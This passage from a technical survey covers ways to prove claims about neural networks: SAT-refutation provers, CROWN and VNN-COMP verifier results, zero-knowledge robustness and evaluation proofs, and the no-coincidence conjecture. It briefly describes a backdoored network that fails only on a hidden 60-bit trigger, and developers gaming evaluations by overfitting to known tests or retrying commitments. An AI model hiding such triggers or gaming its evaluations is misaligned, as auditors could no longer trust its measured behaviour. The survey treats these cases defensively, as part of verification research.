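*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines* also covers problems in which each constraint is a whole circuit, so the circuit's gates don't need their own variables. But each constraint may depend on at most n^(9/10) of the n variables, which is about 500 when n is 1,000. A network's output usually depends on all its inputs, so a claim about the output doesn't directly fit this form.

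The refutation removes the support for some lower bounds. For example, Froese and colleagues' lower bound for ReLU networks assumed that 3SAT takes exponential time. The bound may still be true, but their argument no longer establishes it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the refutation as a reason to look for lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis.

The limit on polynomial-time provers doesn't rely on the exponential time hypothesis. The function 2^(n/√log n) still grows faster than any polynomial, so the new algorithm doesn't put NP in BPP or collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

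### Provers that start from a solver

*SAT solvers* are programs that decide whether a formula is satisfiable, and in practice they are often far faster than brute force. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver outputs an assignment that anyone can check. If not, it outputs a certificate of unsatisfiability. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues mention certificates of hundreds of terabytes, far too large for a client with a laptop.

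An interactive proof would spare the client from reading the certificate, but the provers of 1989 can't use the solver's work. Even if a solver refutes the formula in a second, these provers still go through the whole table of assignments. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues therefore ask for a prover that is *competitive* with a given solver, meaning that on every formula it takes longer than the solver by at most a factor polynomial in the formula's length. Such a prover is fast whenever the solver is, though both are slow on hard formulas.

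#### Decision diagrams

*Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first protocol of this kind, which uses *binary decision diagrams*. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that reads a function's variables one at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. To determine whether an odd number of 100 variables are true, the chart only has to track whether the count so far is odd, so it needs about 200 nodes, while the full truth table has 2^100 rows.

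A small diagram also makes the multilinear extension easy to evaluate at any point. The prover works up from the ends of the diagram. At a node whose variable has the value r, it adds 1 − r times the result of the 0 branch to r times the result of the 1 branch. With two variables and the point (5, 7), the result is −4 · 7 + 5 · (−6) = −58. With 100 variables, the calculation takes a few hundred steps.

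The protocol handles formulas with any mixture of "for every" and "there is" quantifiers. Its total running time is proportional to that of the standard algorithm for decision diagrams, and the verifier's time is polynomial in the length of the formula. But some functions require exponentially large diagrams, and modern SAT solvers don't use this method.

#### Resolution

Many solvers can justify an unsatisfiable result with *resolution*, which combines two clauses to remove a variable. For example, "x OR y" and "NOT x OR NOT z" together imply "y OR NOT z". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated resolution can produce the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

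Deriving the empty clause from the formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables takes seven steps. Four steps remove x₁ and leave the four possible clauses on x₂ and x₃. Two more leave "x₃" and "NOT x₃", and the last gives the empty clause. This list of steps, called a *refutation*, also proves that the network built from the formula outputs 0 on every Boolean input.

Czerner, Esparza and colleagues built a protocol for the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method from 1960 that removes one variable at a time from the whole formula. To do this, they needed an unusual translation into polynomials. Each clause becomes a product that is 1 when the clause is false, with the factor 1 − x for x and x³ for NOT x, and the formula becomes the sum of these products. With respect to one variable x, the sum has the form

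(1 − x)P + x³Q + R,

where P comes from the clauses with x, Q from those with NOT x, and R from the rest. Resolving every clause in the first group with every clause in the second turns this into PQ + R. The two clauses in the example above become (1 − x)(1 − y) + x³z³, and the step gives (1 − y)z³, which is the translation of "y OR NOT z".

The translation works because it uses x³. The coefficient of x³ is Q and the coefficient of x is −P, so the verifier can read both from a polynomial in x and calculate the result of the step. If the translation used x instead, the polynomial would be P + R + x(Q − P), and the verifier couldn't separate P from Q.

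The Davis–Putnam procedure creates a new clause for every pair, so refutations can grow very quickly. Modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster.

#### Any resolution refutation

Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, extended the approach to every resolution refutation. Their system, ResCertify, encodes the refutation as three polynomials. One contains the numbered list of clauses, and the other two give the numbers of the two clauses from which each new clause follows. The verifier has to check that

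- the list begins with the clauses of the formula;
- it ends with the empty clause;
- each new clause refers only to earlier ones;
- every assignment that satisfies the two earlier clauses also satisfies the new one.

Each condition becomes the claim that some polynomial is 0 everywhere, which the verifier tests at a random point. The prover can compute its answers by working through the refutation rather than the table of assignments, because each clause is a simple product.

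The verifier also needs to know that all answers about the three polynomials come from the same fixed polynomials. To ensure this, ResCertify uses a second prover that answers without knowing what the verifier has asked the first. As Thaler explains, a commitment can replace the second prover, but the result is then only an argument.

The table compares the four provers on a formula with n variables, leaving out constant factors. L is the length of the formula and M is the length of the refutation.

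| Prover | What it starts from | Prover's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck on the formula | The formula alone | At most L² × 2ⁿ | n + L |
| Decision diagrams | The solver's diagrams | The solver's time | Polynomial in L |
| Davis–Putnam | A Davis–Putnam refutation | n² × M | n² + L |
| ResCertify | Any resolution refutation | n × M | L + log M |

In tests, ResCertify finished all but 16 of 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas within an hour each. The formulas had up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. A table of all assignments to 250 variables would have about 10^75 rows, so the prover does far less work than brute force would require.

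On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a program that checks the whole refutation, and the prover's messages were about 1,000 times shorter than the refutation. The prover took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that found the refutation. Picosat is no longer among the best solvers, and ResCertify doesn't yet support some of the certificate formats that newer solvers use.

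The tested program doesn't check that the answers come from polynomials of the right form, so its verifier has to trust the prover on this point. The full protocol performs the check, but the verifier still can't tell whether the two provers are secretly communicating. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues conclude that such protocols guard against faulty solvers but not against an attacker, so a client who suspects a developer of dishonesty would need a version with commitments.

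The work ResCertify requires depends on the length of the refutation, and some formulas have only very long ones. For example, the pigeonhole formulas, which state that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes, require resolution refutations whose length is exponential in the size of the formula. These refutations are too long for the prover to write down, however fast the verifier is.

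Neural networks also produce much larger formulas than those in the experiment. With one variable per gate, the formula for the million-gate network from the first table would have about a million variables instead of 250. A solver would have to find a refutation of that formula before the prover could begin.

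## When does a claim about every input have a short certificate?

A *certificate* is a written object that lets anyone check a universal claim with one ordinary computation. A resolution refutation is one example, but certificates that use the network's arithmetic can be much shorter.

Suppose a program V reads a network's weights, a claim and a certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the claim. "V accepts this certificate" is a claim about a single run of V, so GKR or a similar system can prove it. If the developer has committed to the weights, the client doesn't need to see the weights or the certificate. The client still has to trust V, but V is public and the same for every network, so experts only need to examine it once.

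A long certificate is mainly a problem for the prover. If it has many similar parts, GKR can check them as copies of one circuit, with little extra work for the client. But the prover has to find, commit to and process every part. Unless NP = coNP, some true claims have no short certificate, so whether one exists depends on the structure of the particular network and claim.

### Two cases for infinitely many inputs

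Let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where both inputs are between 0 and 1. This network computes the distance between its inputs, so its output never exceeds 1. A prover can't show this bound by trying every input, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, replaces every value in the network with a range. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that f is at most 2, but that bound is too weak because the ranges don't record that the two ReLUs can't both equal 1 on the same input.

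Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and f equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and f equals x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

A program can check each case by adding inequalities. In the first case, a counterexample would need x₁ − x₂ > 1, but adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. The certificate only has to list what to multiply each inequality by before adding, which here is always 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The complete certificate consists of one split and two short lists of multipliers.

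### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

*Linear relaxation* proves the same claim without a split. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the bounds are still formulas in x₁ and x₂, whereas interval arithmetic keeps only numbers.

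*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN, an algorithm that applies this method to deep networks. CROWN starts with the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer and works back to the input, replacing each ReLU with a line. To bound 3·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) from above, for example, it needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second, because the minus sign reverses the inequality. The final bound is a linear function of the input, so its maximum over a box of inputs is easy to find.

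The lines depend on the range of each ReLU's input, so CROWN repeats the calculation for every layer. For a network with m layers of n neurons, this takes time proportional to m²n³. CROWN is therefore fast enough for fairly large networks, but it is *incomplete*, meaning its bound may be too loose to prove a true claim.

For example, g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) + x₁ + x₂ equals twice the larger input, so it is at most 2. The relaxation replaces f with 1, so it bounds g by the maximum of 1 + x₁ + x₂, which is 3. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the exact bound of 2, because g equals 2x₁ in one case and 2x₂ in the other.

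| Upper bound from | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 1 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 2 |

### How the cases multiply

A ReLU is *undecided* if its input can be positive or negative over the network inputs being considered. Splitting on k undecided ReLUs can produce 2^k cases, one for each combination of signs.

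A network that adds up k copies of g, each with its own two inputs, outputs at most 2k. Each copy contributes 3 to the relaxed bound before a split and 2 after it, so the bound reaches 2k only after a split on every copy. For k = 30, that makes about a billion cases.

A far shorter certificate proves separately that each copy's output is at most 2, using two cases per copy, and then adds the bounds. For k = 30, this takes 60 cases. A prover can find this certificate only if it detects that the network consists of independent parts.

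A weaker claim can also have a shorter certificate. To prove that the total for 30 copies is at most 75 instead of 60, 15 splits in each branch are enough, or 32,768 cases. Restricting the inputs can remove the need for splits. If x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most 0.4, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so neither ReLU is undecided.

### What verifiers can prove

The best programs for proving universal claims combine relaxation with splitting, in a method called *branch and bound*. They first look for a counterexample and compute a relaxed bound. If neither settles the claim, they split on an undecided ReLU or divide the range of an input, and repeat the process on each part. (These programs are usually called verifiers, although they do the work of a prover.)

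Researchers compare them every year at VNN-COMP, a competition whose 2026 results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. It ran on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory and had short time limits, such as 20 seconds for each sentence-classification problem. The table shows its results on eight of the 24 groups of problems.

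| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Translated 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
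| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 images | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*, the claim that the network gives the same classification to every image within a small distance ε of a given one. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each image has 3,072 values, and each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, so a claim covers up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466. These images would all look alike to a person, and the claim doesn't cover any others.

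The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG16 but only 123 of 200 about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Part of the difference comes from how the problems were chosen. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the designers of the transformer problems left out claims that a basic version of CROWN could already prove. Some of the VGG16 claims allow changes to only a single pixel.

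The control-system claims cover every state within fixed limits instead of a small region around one example. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these claims, but the networks have at most six inputs. It also settled all 100 problems made from 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The hardness results concern how the work grows with the size of the formula, so this doesn't contradict them.

#### Training networks that are easier to certify

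Developers can also choose networks with shorter certificates. For example, writing f as x₁ − x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) leaves its outputs unchanged but raises the upper bound from interval arithmetic to 3 instead of 2. The length of a certificate therefore depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems that extend the universal approximation property of neural networks to interval arithmetic. These theorems show that networks suited to interval bounds exist, but the construction probably requires a network whose size is exponential in the size of the input domain. In practice, developers include interval bounds in the training objective.

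This has not yet made certification routine. Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of the claims overall and 14% of those about the worst network. One network classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN certified a correct and robust answer for only 66%. With a larger ε of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35%.

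### Checking the verifier's work

A counterexample is easy to check, but if a verifier reports that none exists, its users have to trust a complex program. The competition's organisers also lack a direct check. They treat a "proved" result as wrong if another program finds a valid counterexample, so an error can go unnoticed if no counterexample is found.

In the 2026 results, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about vision transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its results on these problems can't establish that. The designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT had ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

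The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no such errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A certificate would let users check such a program's results without auditing its code.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, showed how to produce a certificate for a claim about every input to a neural network. The certificate is a tree that records every case split, and each leaf contains the Farkas multipliers that rule out a counterexample in that case. A checker confirms that the splits cover all possibilities, then adds up the inequalities at each leaf. The check needs no division, so it fits well into an arithmetic circuit.

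Trees can also contain *lemmas*, which derive one bound from another. In the small network, the bound x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 implies that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1. As *PICID* (2025) explains, a lemma applies to the whole subtree below the point where the verifier derives it, so the verifier doesn't have to prove it again at each leaf.

The certificates can still be very large. A leaf needs roughly one multiplier for every equation in the network. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, that is at least 300 numbers, or 2.4 kilobytes at 8 bytes each, so a tree with a million leaves would take at least 2.4 gigabytes. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that certificates use a lot of memory and that verifiers must switch off some optimisations to produce them. They propose proving the claim for a simpler network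 and then proving that the result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shorten certificates after the verifier has finished.

Rounding errors can affect the checker too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checker built into the verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a language that also supports formal proofs about programs, and uses Imandra to prove that the Farkas argument is sound. If a leaf fails the check, the claim may still be true, and another solver can supply a new proof for that leaf.

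VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proved claims. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

### Proving robustness without revealing the weights

These certificates reveal a great deal about a network. Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, which combines CROWN with a proof system so that a developer can prove local robustness while keeping the weights secret. PANDA uses Thaler's sumcheck for matrix products and a GKR version of LogUp, much like the systems that prove single outputs of language models.

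The developer first runs CROWN as usual, then commits to the weights and all the intermediate bounds. The proof shows that the bounds follow from the weights without repeating CROWN's search for good lines. For a ReLU, the prover only has to show that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the input interval. ReLU is convex, so the line can't fall below it in between.

For an S-shaped activation function such as tanh, checking the gap between a line and the curve at no more than four points is enough to cover every number in a range. The gap is smallest either at one of the two ends of the range or where the line and the curve have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has a given slope at no more than two points.

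The largest ReLU network in the tests classifies handwritten digits and has 2.9 million weights.

| | CROWN alone | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute or prove the bound | 0.44 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Time for the client to check it | No separate check | 9.6 seconds |
| Proof size | None | 17 MB |

Both programs ran on a CPU, and PANDA used a single core. With tanh instead of ReLU, PANDA took 334 seconds. An earlier system, FairProof, went through the possible combinations of active ReLUs, which limited it to networks with about 100 weights.

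The version of PANDA that was measured doesn't hide the network's weights, although Zhong and colleagues expect hiding them to add only a small constant factor to the prover's time. PANDA also rounds CROWN's numbers to integers, and no theorem limits the effect of the rounding, so a valid proof strictly concerns the integer calculation rather than the robustness of the original network. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved. Azkaban, another system from 2026, does prove that its rounding is safe, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces larger proofs.

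Each PANDA proof covers one region of inputs without splitting it into cases. If a claim needed a million cases and each took 226 seconds, proving them separately would take one core about seven years.

Some clients also need to hide their own data, such as a patient's symptoms. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that lets the client and the developer compute CROWN's bounds together without showing each other their inputs. The computation takes 0.1 to 200 seconds. The protocol assumes that both parties follow it, so it doesn't protect the client from a developer who cheats.

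### Why language models are harder

Qwen2.5-32B, the model that Sable proved, has about 230 times as many weights as VGG16 and 11,000 times as many as PANDA's largest network. Its attention layers also multiply variables by each other and apply softmax, which are both harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

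Prompts also have no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Replacing one token replaces a list of thousands of numbers with a different list. A box that contains both lists also contains vastly many points that correspond to no token, and it may leave many of the model's internal units undecided. A claim that a model never gives harmful instructions has to cover very different prompts, so there is no central example to build a box around.

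The sentence-classification problems at VNN-COMP illustrate the difficulty. Their designers took a sentence, generated paraphrases of it, and used a separate language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of numbers. The claim covers the smallest box around these lists. It concerns only a classifier with 4,000 weights, not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, where the claim doesn't apply.

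### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The network made of 30 copies of g has a certificate with 60 cases instead of a billion because its parts are independent. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, might reveal structure in real models that also allows short certificates.

Suppose a model has to find the largest of ten whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^10 possible lists, or about 10^18. Suppose a researcher discovers that the model gives each number a score and always picks the number with the highest score. To prove that the model is always right, the researcher only has to check that the scores increase from 0 to 63, which takes 63 comparisons.

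*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy over all possible lists for small transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers. Running the model on every list gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. Proofs that used more knowledge of the model's mechanism needed less computation, and explanations that matched the mechanism more closely gave tighter bounds.

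*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a bound that holds in the worst case. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is weak but still true, so the explanation can come from someone the client doesn't trust.

Real weights also contain small deviations from any simple pattern, and these limit the method. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that doesn't examine the terms has to allow for a total as large as 10, which may be enough to change the model's answer. Examining every term makes the proof longer. These allowances add up over several steps, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle to short proofs.

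Their models had a single attention-only layer. Even for these models, they couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about the *OV circuit*, which determines what an attention head passes on from the tokens it selects. They suggest that larger models may require heuristic guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case proofs.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, have asked when a short explanation should exist. Eric Neyman set out their conjecture in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

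The idea comes from Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. For example, most of them expect every digit to appear equally often in π. If some digits were more common for no reason, that would be an extraordinary coincidence, and nobody has seen any sign of a reason. The general principle is that an extraordinary coincidence has an explanation.

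The conjecture makes this precise for *reversible circuits*, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit on 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept;
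- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each of their outputs would end in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The probability of getting none would be about 10^−445. A circuit that flips the last bit of its input obviously has property P, because every input that ends in 0 gives an output that ends in 1. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short string can describe, even if that structure is far less obvious.

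Property P is a universal claim, but the advice string is weaker than a certificate because V must reject most random circuits but may accept some circuits that lack P. For example, the conjecture allows V to accept a circuit that flips the last bit of every input except one that its designer has hidden. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the advice strings would be short certificates for a coNP-complete problem, and NP would equal coNP.

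The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice string. For example, a designer could rewrite a simple circuit until its structure was unrecognisable. The original design and the list of changes would still be a short explanation, but an outsider might have no practical way to recover them.

One objection is that coincidences do happen. Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, replies that the number of possibilities matters. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 events, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance. An explanation would be needed only if many more than that happened.

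Hilton also says the researchers would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits often had property P, because the property would then be no coincidence. They consider this very unlikely.

Disproving the conjecture would be difficult. If P = NP, V could ignore the advice string and decide in polynomial time whether a circuit has the property. So as long as almost all random circuits lack the property, a disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP. A single convincing counterexample would also be hard to produce, because a short proof that a circuit has the property is itself a kind of explanation. Neyman points out that a disproof could instead show that every V misses some circuit without identifying which one.

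The evidence for the conjecture is limited. Neyman reports that in experiments, small circuits built to have the property showed very obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture a stronger claim without making it more likely to be true.

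The conjecture dates from 2023. The centre's researchers say their wider programme partly depends on it, although they haven't worked on it directly for some time. In 2025 they turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling can reveal.

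## What can be proved about most inputs, or about each input as it arrives?

Random sampling gives a bound on how often a network fails, and the number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. The bound still allows rare failures, which an attacker may know how to trigger. Checking each answer as it arrives can catch those failures too, if a program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

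### What k passed tests show

Suppose inputs come from a fixed distribution and a network fails on a fraction p of them. The network passes k independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^k, which is below 5% whenever p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/k). So after k tests without a failure, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For large k this is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One passed test gives a bound of 95%, 100 tests give 3%, and 10,000 give 0.03%.

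The 5% is a soundness error, meaning that a network with a failure rate above the bound passes all the tests with probability below 5%. Reducing this error to one in a million takes fewer than five times as many tests, but reducing the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. A failure rate of 0.03% still means about 4,800 bad replies in 16 million requests.

Suppose a network misbehaves only when 60 particular bits of the input match a stored pattern. If the bits are random, a test triggers the failure with probability 2^−60, or about one in 10^18, so 10,000 tests will almost certainly all pass. The resulting bound, that the failure rate is below 0.03%, is correct. But anyone who knows the pattern can cause the failure with every request. A tester who doesn't know it would need about 3 × 2^60 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take about 110 years at a billion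 tests per second.

The bound also applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in Welsh and a model fails on all of them. A set of 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing no Welsh, and if the service later opens in Wales, the model will fail every new user who writes in Welsh. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c. For an attacker who always enters the 60-bit pattern, c is 2^60.

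### Why the verifier must choose the tests last

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent of the weights. If the prover chooses the tests, it can pick inputs on which it knows the network succeeds, and even a network that fails on half of all inputs has many of these. If the verifier chooses the tests but announces them before the weights are fixed, the developer can train the network to memorise 10,000 answers. The developer must therefore commit to the weights before the verifier draws the tests. Similarly, in sumcheck the prover sends each polynomial before it learns the random value.

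Repeated attempts also weaken the bound. A network whose failure rate is just above the bound passes with probability just under 5%, so a developer who submits 20 such networks gets at least one accepted about 64% of the time. The verifier can count the attempts and, for 20 of them, allow only a 0.25% chance of error on each, which takes twice as many tests. It also needs new tests for every attempt, because the developer has seen the old ones.

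A hash of the commitment could select the tests without a live verifier, as in Fiat–Shamir. But the developer could then make small changes to the weights and retry in private until the hash selected easy tests. Requiring a soundness error of 2^−100 would make this infeasible, but 10,000 passed tests would then support a weaker bound, 0.7% instead of 0.03%.

### Proving a test score

When the weights are secret, the verifier can't run the tests, so the developer has to prove the results. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang et al., 2023) includes protocols for proving the accuracy of a model that a provider serves. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a system that handles many kinds of models, from linear regression to small transformers.

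In their system, the developer produces one proof for each test input, and every proof contains the same hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs and work out the score. A further proof can combine the results and reveal only the score, not the individual outputs. Users can later demand a proof that a particular reply came from weights with the same hash.

In 2024, proving took 0.3 seconds per input for a network with 3,600 weights, but 46 minutes per token for a language model with 250,000 weights. At the language model's speed, proving 10,000 one-token answers would take 322 days. Sable now proves about 44 tokens per second for a model more than 100,000 times as large.

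Speed doesn't help when the developer has already seen the tests. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could overfit a model to a public benchmark, prove its score and serve that same model. All the proofs would be valid even if the model did poorly on other inputs.

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, prevents this by fixing the order of the steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and the range of values it will accept.
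2. The developer fixes the circuit that computes the measure and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting value.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the value is in the range.

The standard measure is next-token loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that follow. The auditor can instead compare the losses on texts about two groups of people, or measure the loss on a single private document. A very low loss on that document suggests that the model has memorised it. Other people can check the finished proof, but they have to trust that the auditor didn't show the developer the texts before the commitment.

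For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. A model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second. The developer makes the commitment once per model, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. These proving times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, some interpolated, rather than timings of a complete proof. Earlier systems that prove the training itself are far slower. One takes 882 seconds for a single training step of a network with 10 million weights.

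At 42 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 texts would take about five days on one processor. That is practical for an audit, but the result applies only to the kind of text the auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* cites an experiment in which further training reduced a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A proof of the improvement on biomedical text would not reveal the higher loss on the original kind.

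### Could another model do better?

A model with 80% accuracy may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the task is. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a buyer deciding whether to pay a million dollars for such a model. With about 18,400 random labelled examples, the buyer can measure its accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. But the claim that no model of this kind does much better is a universal claim, this time about models instead of inputs.

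A proof that the seller ran the agreed training program doesn't establish this claim. As Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) note in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, the seller might have used bad data, or the training might have gone badly even though every step was correct. They define *PAC verification* instead, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. Both parties can draw labelled examples from an unknown distribution, and they agree on a class of possible models. The verifier ends by rejecting or by outputting a model, and two conditions must hold:

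- With an honest prover, the verifier outputs a model whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- No prover can make the verifier output a worse model with probability above δ.

The honest prover must also be efficient, both in its running time and in the number of examples it uses.

For simple classes of models, a short certificate can show that every model in the class makes many errors. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each model is a threshold that outputs 0 below some point and 1 from that point on. The seller offers the threshold 0.5, which has an error rate of 20%. The seller also claims that 10% of all examples lie below 0.4 and have the label 1, while another 10% lie above 0.6 and have the label 0. A threshold that gets any example in the first group right must output 1 on every larger input, so it gets the whole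 second group wrong. Every threshold therefore gets at least one whole group wrong and has an error rate of at least 10%, so the seller's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. The buyer only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups, which takes a fixed number of examples for a given precision.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this to models made of d thresholds side by side, each with its own pair of groups. Learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to d, but the verifier needs only about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The verifier guarantees an error rate of at most twice the lowest possible, plus ε.

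The verifier needs fewer examples because it tests whether they are spread over the groups as the prover claims, instead of measuring each group separately. In the simplest case, the prover claims that a million groups are equally common. The verifier's 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs, so if the claim is true, it expects about 50 pairs in which both examples come from the same group. If half of the groups were empty and the rest were twice as common, it would expect about 100. The verifier can detect this difference even though it never sees an example from most of the groups.

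The saving can't be much larger than this. Shafer describes a later result with Saachi Mutreja that every class needs at least about √d/ε² examples for verification. Here d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also construct a class where the verifier needs about as many examples as a learner if it has to output a model from the class.

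A prover can also collect data that is harder to obtain, so that the verifier doesn't have to. Some functions are easy to learn when the learner can choose the inputs, for example by ordering laboratory experiments, but are thought to be hard to learn from random examples. The verifier can ask the prover to run the experiments and arrange its requests so that it already knows a random part of the answers. A prover that lies about many results will then contradict an answer the verifier knows. This works for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees, as long as every input is equally likely.

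These results concern specific classes of functions with known mathematical structure. *Refereed Learning* (2025) observes that most related work checks whether someone ran a particular learning algorithm, rather than evaluating a finished model whose training is unknown. So for a large language model, the buyer can verify a score but has no comparable proof that the score is close to the best possible.

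### Claims about the data

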